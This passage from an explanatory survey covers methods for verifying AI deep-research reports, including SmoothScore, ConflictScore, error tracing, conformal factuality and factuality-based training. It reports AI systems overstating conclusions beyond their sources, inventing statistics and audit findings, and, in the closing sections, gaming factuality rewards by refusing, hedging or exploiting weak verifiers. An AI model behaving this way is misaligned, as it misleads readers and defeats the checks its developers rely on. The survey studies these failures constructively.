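They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary by adding the events one at a time in the new order. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order,

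$$D = \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

for $n$ events. At the easiest of four levels, 80% to 90% of pairs were reversed, and at the hardest only 5% to 15%. Annotators checked 200 of the deceptive summaries and found that nearly all of them kept the original events but changed the meaning.

The table shows how well evaluators gave true summaries higher scores than deceptive ones. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

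| Evaluator | Average | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, which checks atomic facts | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole summary | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, which checks facts and their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did not distinguish the two kinds of summary. Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore, which separates events from descriptive facts that have no order, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. It multiplies the share of correct events by $1 - D$, then averages the result with the share of correct descriptive facts, weighted by the number of each. DoveScore did about 15 points better than FActScore, but only one point better than asking the same model to judge the whole summary. That model, GPT-4o mini, is old and small, so current models might do considerably better. Stories also depend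 on the order of events more than most research reports do.

Checking claims with formal logic doesn't solve the problem either. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives examples of statements that follow logically from the facts but mislead people. If tariffs on French goods will rise by 10% whatever happens, it follows that they will rise if interest rates don't fall. Most people would take this to mean that a fall in interest rates would prevent the rise.

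Linguists use the term "implicature" for a meaning that a statement suggests but doesn't state. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that splitting a text can preserve its truth without preserving its implicatures. An extractor could split the new migraine passage into four true claims, about the year, the enrolment, the 30% and the approval, but the list would leave out the false impression that the passage creates. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no accepted test even for whether a split preserves truth.

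### How SmoothScore works

Smoothing means stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than the cited evidence allows. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues introduced SmoothScore to measure it. They count a claim as smoothed only if it is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence and some of that evidence supports at least part of it. A citation check like the one in DeepTRACE can miss such a claim, because a cited page may well support part of it.

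SmoothScore has five steps:

1. **Extract the conclusions.** A language model selects the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. Each is a passage of one to three sentences that keeps its qualifiers, scope and contrasts. The instructions explicitly forbid splitting conclusions into atomic claims.
2. **Collect evidence on both sides.** A support agent goes through every document the report cites, looking for findings that back the claim. A skeptic agent looks for findings that contradict or limit it. The skeptic also notes evidence for limitations the claim already admits, and successes of rival approaches.
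3. **Identify aspects.** The model lists the dimensions of the claim that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
4. **Group the evidence by aspect.** This puts findings on the same point next to each other, whichever side they support.
5. **Score the claim.** GPT-5 decides how much the claim would have to change to represent the evidence faithfully.

| Score | Change needed |
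|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Revise the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe.

One report predicted that reinforcement learning, especially with rewards a program can verify, would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The agents collected 61 items in favour and 77 against. The claim still scored 2, because most of the items against it showed that the method has limits, and the report had not claimed the method was universal. The judge is instructed not to infer the balance of evidence from the number of items on each side.

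SmoothScore would probably catch the original migraine passage. The support agent would find the 30%, the skeptic would find the 8%, and both figures would appear under an aspect such as "which patients benefited". SmoothScore might miss the rewritten passage, because it never states a conclusion for the model to extract. The judge considers only evidence from documents the report cites, so a report could also avoid a bad score by not citing studies that contradict it.

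### How much smoothing there is

Singha Roy and colleagues applied SmoothScore to 5,674 conclusions from 868 reports, which seven systems wrote in response to questions from four datasets. The ranges below cover all four datasets. The last column gives the share of cited pages that each system opened when answering questions from one dataset, ResearcherBench.

| System | Score 3 or more | Score 4 or more | Cited pages opened |
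|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 2% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Unknown |

Every system materially smoothed at least 22% of its reports' main conclusions on every dataset. These rates aren't comparable with error rates for all of a report's claims, because they cover only the main conclusions. The researchers chose open-ended questions that required combining many sources, keeping only 35 of 167 candidates from two of the datasets. Simpler questions would probably lead to less smoothing.

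They describe three common patterns. In one, a report combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. For example, one report claimed that combining three techniques for speeding up AI models "ensures" that very large models stay fast. Each technique had improved efficiency in some settings, but none of the evidence tested all three together. In another, a report extends a result beyond the conditions of the original study. In the third, a report treats an open question as settled. For example, one report claimed that a privacy technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the evidence, it only reduces.

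Some questions, such as which of two methods is more promising, also encourage the system to pick one answer and drop the qualifications.

Gemini wrote the longest reports and generally cited the most documents. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within a single system the number of documents cited had almost no relationship to the score. Something other than the number of citations therefore probably explains the differences between systems.

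### Whether reading the sources helps

An agent can't report a limitation it never saw. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports cited no page it had opened. The figures for the two Claude models are harder to interpret because their search tool returns encrypted page content. The researchers could count only separate requests for a full page, so the models may have read more than the table shows.

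Opening cited pages doesn't by itself prevent smoothing. QUEST opened far more of its cited pages than any other system with a known rate, but it still smoothed heavily. When QUEST visits a page, a separate model reads it and returns only extracts related to what QUEST was looking for, which could easily leave out contrary findings.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested the effect of reading sources directly by having Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions. In some conditions, the models received the full text of every document they had originally cited and could not search the web. In some, they received calibration instructions to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger one, and avoid conclusive language unless the sources justified it.

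| Condition | Luna, score 3 or more | Sonnet 5, score 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the documents and instructions reduced material smoothing by more than half in both models. The reports became 30% to 40% longer and contained slightly fewer main conclusions.

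The rewritten claims often kept their main point. When Luna used web search, it wrote that an AI system should protect its earlier knowledge in a "soft and probabilistic" way rather than keep it "permanently frozen". This claim scored 4 because the sources also contained evidence that freezing works. When Luna was given the documents and instructions, it listed freezing as one of several options, and the rewritten claim scored 1.

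Part of the improvement may come from wording. The instructions warn against the same faults the judge looks for, and SmoothScore doesn't penalize a conclusion for being weaker than its evidence, so a model could improve its score by hedging everything. This could also mislead readers. Chan and colleagues point out that people who hear that something is possible infer that it might not happen. A report with the claim that a proven drug "may" help would get a good SmoothScore but leave the reader with too much doubt.

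### How reliable the scores are

The main test of SmoothScore used only 73 claims, which two of its designers scored without knowing which system had produced each one. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 gave the same score as one of the designers 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time.

Agreement was weaker on which claims were materially smoothed. The first annotator confirmed 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had scored 3 or more. If that rate held for Gemini's reports on ResearcherBench, the share of materially smoothed conclusions would fall from 93% to between 58%, if none of the unflagged claims were smoothed, and 65%, if all of them were. This range is only a rough indication because the confirmation rate may differ between systems.

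Scores also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same score as the first annotator on 27% of claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 19%, and most of the disagreement came from both models scoring more harshly. All the judges ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order, but the gaps between systems varied. The gap between the average scores of Luna and Gemini Deep Research was 0.75 points in the annotator's scoring, 1.33 in GPT-5's and about 1.5 in the other two judges'. The ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

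Another test checked whether the agents had collected useful evidence. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports with this evidence, and the revised reports were then scored against an expert rubric for each question. Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, slightly more than when they revised with the full documents. Revising without new material added about one point or less. But the reports revised with the evidence were two to three times as long as the originals, which gave them more room to meet the rubric's criteria.

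### When sources disagree

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, address a narrower problem, a report that takes one side when its sources are divided. FActScore accepts a claim if the reference text supports it, even if another part of that text contradicts it. ConflictScore compares each atomic claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. If $D^+$ is the set of supporting documents for a claim and $D^-$ the set of contradicting ones, the two measures are

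$$\text{CS-C} = \text{share of claims for which } D^+ \text{ and } D^- \text{ are both non-empty},$$

$$\text{CS-R} = \text{average over claims of } \frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}.$$

In one illustration, each of a response's six claims had at least one supporting document, so FActScore would give the response a perfect 1.0. Four of the claims also had contradicting documents, so the response's CS-C score, where lower is better, was 0.67.

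A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. This rule is meant to reward balance. If some sources recommend a vaccine for everyone and others list exceptions, a claim that mentions both counts as supported by all of them.

In 93.5% of 2,293 test cases, ConflictScore correctly identified whether the documents conflicted. The researchers examined 50 of the labels behind its errors and attributed 28 of them to mistakes in the test data.

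Three models then wrote short reports on 100 topics, using sources known to disagree. About half of the claims in the reports conflicted with at least one source. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement barely helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's CS-C fell from 0.513 to 0.504, and to 0.502 with more detailed instructions, while Qwen3-32B did worse with the detailed instructions than with none.

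The measure may explain some of this. A careful report might state that one study found a benefit and another found none. Extraction splits this into two claims, each contradicted by a source, so the balanced report scores badly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest merging related statements before checking them.

ConflictScore also gives every source equal weight. When the researchers used it to help models revise their answers to multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by one to four points. But one model, which had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, switched to the wrong answer because several documents it had found claimed that chewing it was illegal.

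ConflictScore would probably find no conflict in the migraine passage, because the 30% and the 8% come from the same document, and each document gets only one label per claim. Singha Roy and colleagues point out the broader limitation that a claim can leave out important information even when every cited document supports it.

### Stating the error as a claim

A defender of claim-level checking could reply that all these errors can be written as claims. For example, "The 30% result applies to the trial as a whole" is checkable and false. Chan and colleagues propose a procedure for this called claim expansion. A language model lists the inferences readers are likely to draw from a statement, and a verifier checks each one. The statement's score is the share of inferences that pass.

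| Inference from the rewritten migraine passage | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The drug reduced migraine days for some patients. | True |
| Most participants had chronic migraine. | False: 120 of 412 |
| The trial found a 30% reduction overall. | False: 8% |
| The trial showed that the drug is a good first treatment. | Unsupported |

The passage scores 25% on this list, compared with 100% for its explicit claims.

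Some evidence suggests that models can write such lists. Yi gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a claim and a little context. The models could often work out what a reader would conclude, but found it much harder to identify how the message misled, particularly when it misled by omission. This weakness matters less for claim expansion, because the verifier can look for the missing evidence once it has a specific inference to check.

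But nobody can write a complete list of inferences. A neurologist would know what "chronic migraine" means, so wouldn't draw the second inference in the table. Adding a few obvious inferences, such as that the participants were people, would raise the score without making the passage less misleading. Chan and colleagues also warn that a model might invent inferences or rely on prejudices about minority groups. They haven't tested the procedure, so its error rate is unknown.

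The number of checks also grows quickly when an error depends on how two statements fit together. A report with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs. If six of those claims are its main conclusions, comparing only those with one another would take a manageable 15 checks, but would miss a misleading detail elsewhere.

Overstated certainty is harder to check this way. An evaluator can write the claim "the evidence justifies this conclusion as strongly as the report states it", which is essentially what SmoothScore asks its judge to decide. The two annotators agreed exactly in 58% of cases, which suggests that people often see the answer as a matter of degree.

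Omissions are the hardest case to check. A verifier must search well beyond the report's sources to confirm the claim that no other trial contradicts a result, and even a thorough search might miss an unpublished trial.

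## Using claim verdicts to make reports more truthful

Once a verifier has rejected the claim that the drug cut migraine days by 30%, an editor can correct that one sentence. To prevent the same mistake in the next report, the developer has to find out where it arose, then change how the tool writes or checks its drafts, or train the underlying model differently.

### Tracing an error to its source

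Many deep research tools divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Typically, searchers shorten web pages, researchers turn the extracts into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. Any of these steps could have left out which patients the 30% figure applied to.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, judge each agent only against the material it received. They start with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and a language model asks three questions about the agent that wrote it:

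1. Does the agent's input support the sentence? If not, the agent hallucinated.
2. Did the supporting input have citations? If not, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. Does the sentence carry the citations it needs? If not, the agent lost them.

If the agent passes, the program moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and applies the same questions. It repeats this until it finds a fault or reaches a web page.

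The table shows results for three open-source tools on 20 research tasks. The third column comes from a separate random sample of each agent's sentences.

| Tool | Agent | Faulty sentences in the agent's own output | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
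| MS-Agent | Reporter, which writes the chapters | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults. For TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, the share of hallucinations was 95%. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

AI-Q's researcher made far more mistakes than its orchestrator but got much less of the blame, partly because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. The method also works backwards and stops at the first fault, so if the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator gets the blame. A developer who fixes the last agent may therefore uncover errors from earlier ones.

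The method also makes mistakes. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it gave the same verdict as human annotators 76% of the time.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q based on their results. The first gave the orchestrator word-for-word extracts from single pages instead of the researcher's notes, because these extracts were AI-Q's most reliable material, with faults in only 3.8% of them. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

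| Version of AI-Q | Claims that their citations support | Citations that support their claims | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The five-point gain in the first column, which Hirsch and colleagues call substantial, could be due to chance, because with only 50 tasks those three figures have standard errors of three to four points. The evidence that extracts improve citation precision is somewhat stronger. After the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose to 23.0%, as one would expect if the orchestrator's faults had been hiding some of the researcher's.

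### Faults in planning and reading

Commercial tools rarely give outsiders a full record of what their agents did. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* reconstructs each agent's steps from what the tools display on their web pages. Its benchmark, DeepHalluBench, checks the plans and intermediate summaries of six tools as well as their final reports. Grok doesn't display its plans, so the planning figures cover only five tools.

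| Step | Fault | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | No retrieved source supports the claim | 9.8% (Perplexity) | 15.1% (Grok) |
| Summarizing | The cited source doesn't support the claim, but another retrieved source does | 7.5% (OpenAI) | 21.4% (Salesforce) |
| Planning | The tool ignores a condition in the user's request | 4.2% (OpenAI) | 28.5% (Salesforce) |
| Planning | An action departs from the request | 0.4% (Gemini) | 3.9% (OpenAI) |
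| Planning | An action builds on an earlier hallucination | 0.2% (Perplexity) | 1.8% (Qwen) |

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers chose 75 of the 100 questions because two other tools had hallucinated most on them, and wrote the other 25 to have no answer.

They also looked for chains in which one hallucination led to another. In Gemini and OpenAI's tool, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the research. The researchers take this as a sign that early mistakes cascade, and recommend correcting errors early. But the first error in a chain must come before the others. If errors were spread evenly and any two were equally likely to be linked, the earlier one would fall in the first third $1 - (2/3)^2$, or 56%, of the time. The observed share is therefore weak evidence that early errors are especially harmful.

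It may be more useful to know that the tools drew most heavily on what they had found early, even when later pages were more relevant. They also favoured information that many passages repeated. Among highly relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. That preference could easily produce the migraine error if dozens of news stories repeated the 30% figure and only the trial's own results contained the 8%.

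### Writing from a list of facts

A tool can collect claims first and write a report from them, instead of extracting claims from a finished report. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) introduces one such tool, CLAIMWRITER. It extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims linked to their sources.

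Wu put CLAIMWRITER into three existing deep research systems without changing how they searched. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, so a rate of 10% would drop to between 2.2% and 3.8%. Recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, which suggests the reports didn't become more accurate simply by leaving things out. Overall quality stayed about the same.

Wu measured these gains with CLAIMPROBE, a claim-level audit from the same paper. It checks reports against the retrieved evidence, so an error repeated from a source wouldn't count as a hallucination.

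Research on a related task supports the approach. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) tested ways for a model to add new information to an existing document. Giving the model a list of claims rather than the source text improved the precision and recall of what it added.

A writer working from a list of facts can still word them too strongly. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), which concerns reports on statistical analyses, therefore sets limits on the wording in advance. Each claim gets an entry in a ledger with its source, numbers, direction of effect and permitted strength. An auditor adds warnings, and a controller can then lower the permitted strength but not raise it. In one example, an analysis found 10,041 associations, but only 8 remained after adjusting for body mass index. The ledger entry for this result allows only cautious language and forbids the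 phrase "independent obesity effect".

An entry for the migraine trial might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Among 120 patients with chronic migraine, the drug cut monthly migraine days by 30% |
| Source | The trial's published results |
| Warning | Applies to a subgroup, and the overall fall was 8% |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden wording | "The trial found a 30% reduction" |

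This would prevent the original error only if the extraction step had recorded the patient group. Otherwise, the ledger would keep the wrong claim. Statistical software can fill in such a ledger directly from its output, but a deep research tool has to extract most of its facts from prose. The writer can also still wrongly present one correct entry as following from another.

### Updating a report when a source changes

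Links between claims and sources also make a report easier to update. Suppose the trial's publisher corrects the enrolment from 412 to 421. A tool with linked claims can replace the number and revise only the passages that use it. Without the links, it would have to search the text for every sentence that depended on the old number, or rewrite the whole report. Wu found that CLAIMWRITER carried changed facts into the revised report more often than the other update methods tested, and at a lower cost.

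The tool also needs a rule for sources it can no longer open. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) gives its writing agent a note on each old source, with one of four labels.

| Label | Instruction to the writer |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Keep the sentences |
| Updated | Rewrite the sentences with the new facts |
| Unverified, because the page failed to load | Keep the old facts |
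| Dead, because the site reports that the page is gone | Treat the source's facts as unsupported |

The third rule keeps a temporary website fault from removing much of a report. The fourth is harsher because it can remove a true claim, such as a trial's result, when a journal reorganizes its website. A tool could reasonably look for an archived copy or another source before removing the claim.

### Revising the draft

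A tool can also check and repair a draft before the user sees it. *Wyvern* (2026) describes a system that splits each paragraph into atomic claims and checks them against the sources cited in that paragraph. One agent receives the failed claims, the reasons they failed and summaries of the sources, then revises or removes the unsupported text. Another agent then adjusts the headings, since a section called "A 30% reduction" would need a new title if that figure were removed.

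*RH-RAG* (2026) accepts a section if the retrieved evidence supports at least 80% of its claims. Otherwise it turns the failed claims into new searches and rewrites the section, for up to three rounds. Whether a section passes depends on how finely the system splits it into claims. The factual part of the migraine passage would fail if split into three claims but pass if split into seven, and the report would then include the false 30% figure.

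Searching again before deleting a claim makes sense because claims often fail checks only for lack of evidence. Many claims in *AgenticFinBench*, for example, were true but ungrounded.

Each rewrite can also damage text that was already correct. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that deep research agents are unreliable at revising reports over several turns. A safer system would therefore let the agent edit only the sentences with claims that failed verification, then check that the other claims had not changed.

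### How conformal factuality sets a threshold

A tool that deletes doubtful claims needs a threshold for how much doubt to allow. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) showed how to set this threshold so that everything left in an answer is true with a chosen probability. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to give guarantees about new predictions.

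The method needs a confidence score for each claim. One way to get it is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers contain the claim. The method also needs a calibration set of $n$ answers in which people have labelled every claim true or false. For answer $i$, let $r_i$ be the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none. Deleting every claim with a score of $r_i$ or less would leave only true claims. The threshold for new answers is

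$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil \text{-th smallest of } r_1, \ldots, r_n,$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of leaving in a false claim.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers, and their highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. If $\alpha$ is 20%, then $(9+1) \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. The tool deletes every claim that scores 0.70 or less.

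The guarantee comes from ranking answers by the score of their highest-scoring false claim. If a tenth answer comes from the same mix of questions, it is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the lowest eight, which puts its highest-scoring false claim at or below the threshold. The tool then deletes that claim and every other false claim in the answer.

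Suppose the year in the migraine passage scores 0.95, the enrolment 0.90 and the 30% reduction 0.60. The tool would delete the claim of a 30% reduction, and everything left would be true. But readers would no longer learn whether the drug works. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, since it contains no false claims.

The 80% is an average over all questions, so a tool could reach it by doing well on other topics while failing on most medical questions. The guarantee also no longer applies if the new questions differ from the calibration set, so a threshold based on celebrity biographies gives no guarantee for drug trials. "True" here means whatever the people who labelled the calibration set accepted as true.

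### How much text the guarantee costs

On biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto guaranteed an 80% to 90% chance that a text contained no false claims, while keeping most of the original text. A research report would probably lose much more of its text, because a single false claim anywhere in it counts as a failure.

A simple model shows how quickly the loss of true claims grows with the number of false claims in a report. Suppose false claims have confidence scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a true claim scores below $t$ with probability $t^{10}$. A random true claim then outranks a random false one 91% of the time. If every report has $k$ false claims with independent scores, a 90% chance of removing them all requires a threshold of $0.9^{1/k}$. The share of true claims that survive is then $1 - 0.9^{10/k}$.

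| False claims per report | True claims kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 10% |

A 200-claim report with 95% true claims would have ten false ones, and the tool would delete nine-tenths of the true claims to remove those ten. The exact numbers depend on the invented scores, but with any imperfect score, a guarantee for an entire long report will mean losing many true claims. Applying the method to a short summary or to the main conclusions seems more practical.

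*Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses both the averaging and the lost text. Its method can adjust the guarantee to the type of question, and it lowers the guaranteed probability of correctness when a higher one would delete too much text. The paper also shows how to train the confidence score so that the method keeps more claims.

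#### Claims that depend on each other

The original method treats each claim separately, so it could delete the claim of a 30% reduction and keep a recommendation based on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) addresses this with a graph that links each claim to the ones it relies on. Its method keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that justify it, so deleting the 30% claim would also delete the recommendation.

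On mathematics problems, this stricter method reached 90% factuality and kept at least 80% of the claims. Mathematics is a favourable case because each step has fairly clear premises. A research report might base a recommendation on a trial, a cost estimate and unstated medical knowledge, and a model could easily miss one of these premises.

#### Making a claim less specific

Deletion isn't the only way to deal with an uncertain claim. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, propose a system that writes less specific versions of each claim and publishes the most specific one that a calibrated check allows. For the migraine passage, the options might be:

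- The drug cut monthly migraine days by 30%.
- The drug reduced monthly migraine days in some patients.
- The trial measured changes in monthly migraine days.

The second version would give the reader true information about the drug's effect, whereas deleting the claim would leave a gap. But a tool that always used the safest wording would produce a vague report, so an evaluator should measure how much useful detail remains.

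### Trying to disprove each claim

A verifier can look for reasons to reject a claim instead of looking for support. Webhound, a commercial research tool, does this with a second agent that tries to disprove each claim.

*Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* argues that showing a decisive claim is wrong takes less ability than finding the right answer, so a model may be able to catch mistakes in problems it can't reliably solve. Its method checks the claims each attempted solution depends on. With a small open model on a set of mathematics competition problems, the method reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for taking the most common answer, and used 37% fewer tokens.

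A single fact can refute some claims in reports, just as one counterexample can refute a mathematical claim. For example, the 8% figure in the trial's results refutes the claim of a 30% reduction across all participants. Other claims are harder to refute, and may survive an attack even if they are false. An agent that finds nothing against the recommendation may have searched badly, or perhaps nobody has run the trial that would show the drug is worse than an older one.

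An agent told to find faults may also invent them. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), researchers planted absurd statements in real academic documents and asked a language model to find them. When they gave it more documents than it could process, it reported plausible findings that it had made up. An invented objection could cause a research tool to remove a true claim from its report.

Some precautions are fairly easy to add. The tool can give the second agent a few claims at a time and require it to quote the passage behind each objection, so a program can confirm the passage exists. The agent should also have an explicit way to report that it found nothing. SmoothScore has such an option, and its developers had already shown that evidence for and against a claim can improve a revision. Singha Roy and colleagues tell the judge to write "none material" if no objection matters.

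### Training a model on claim verdicts

All the methods so far leave the underlying model unchanged, so it may repeat the same mistakes in its next draft. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used claim verdicts to change the model. They sampled several answers to each question, scored them with a version of FActScore, and paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. They trained the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely. A second version of the method needed no reference text because it scored answers by the model's own confidence in their claims.

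The model trained on FActScore verdicts made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in medical answers than the chat version of Llama 2 at the same size (7 billion parameters). The model is now very old, but the experiment showed that automatic verdicts can improve a model without human labels.

#### What goes wrong when only precision counts

A model rewarded for its share of supported claims can raise that share by making only easy claims or by refusing to answer. DeepHalluBench didn't involve training, but its results show how well refusal can score. Half of its 50 closed questions had no answer. Salesforce's tool correctly rejected 80% of those but answered none of the other 25 correctly. It still had the highest overall accuracy of the six tools in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, at 40%. OpenAI's tool got 28% of each kind right and came third.

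*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found this kind of problem when it used automatic factuality scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model repeatedly writes answers and receives a score for each. The models learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. The researchers therefore added rewards for detail and for relevance to the question. One way to write a reward with these three parts is

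$$R = \frac{S}{N} + \lambda \log(1 + S) + \mu Q,$$

where $N$ is the number of claims, $S$ is the number supported, $Q$ is a judge's rating of how well the answer addresses the question, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. The table compares three invented answers with equal relevance and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision plus detail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
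| 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 1.19 |

Precision alone favours the two-claim answer. Adding the detail reward reverses the order, but then an answer with 12 unsupported claims scores higher than one with 3. A lower $\lambda$ would penalise false claims more heavily and push the model back towards short answers. The relevance rating is also important because without it, the model could earn the detail reward by padding its answer with easy claims.

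Across six benchmarks, the trained model's hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while its answers contained 23% more detail and were no less helpful overall. So a model can become more accurate without saying less, at least in answers much shorter than a research report.

#### Why long reports are harder to train on

Reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, with eight reports per question and 200 claims per report, would take 1.6 million verdicts, even if the model saw each question only once. At the $0.21 per claim that *DeepFact* reported for its cheaper verifier, those verdicts would cost $336,000. This gives developers a strong reason to use faster, less careful verifiers during training.

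The model can then learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier accepts any claim on the same topic as its source, the sentence about the 30% reduction earns the full reward, and training makes similar sentences more likely. The training score would rise even if the reports became less truthful. To detect this, a developer can check a sample of finished reports with a stronger verifier that wasn't used in training, and have people judge some of the claims.

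It is also hard to know which part of the process to reward, because the verdict on a finished sentence comes after dozens of searches, page reads and notes. If the searcher dropped the patient group, penalizing the orchestrator for repeating the 30% could teach it to avoid numbers and wouldn't teach the searcher to keep qualifiers. Error tracing could direct the penalty to the right agent, but Hirsch and colleagues' method disagreed with people on about a quarter of sentences, so some penalties would go to the wrong agent.
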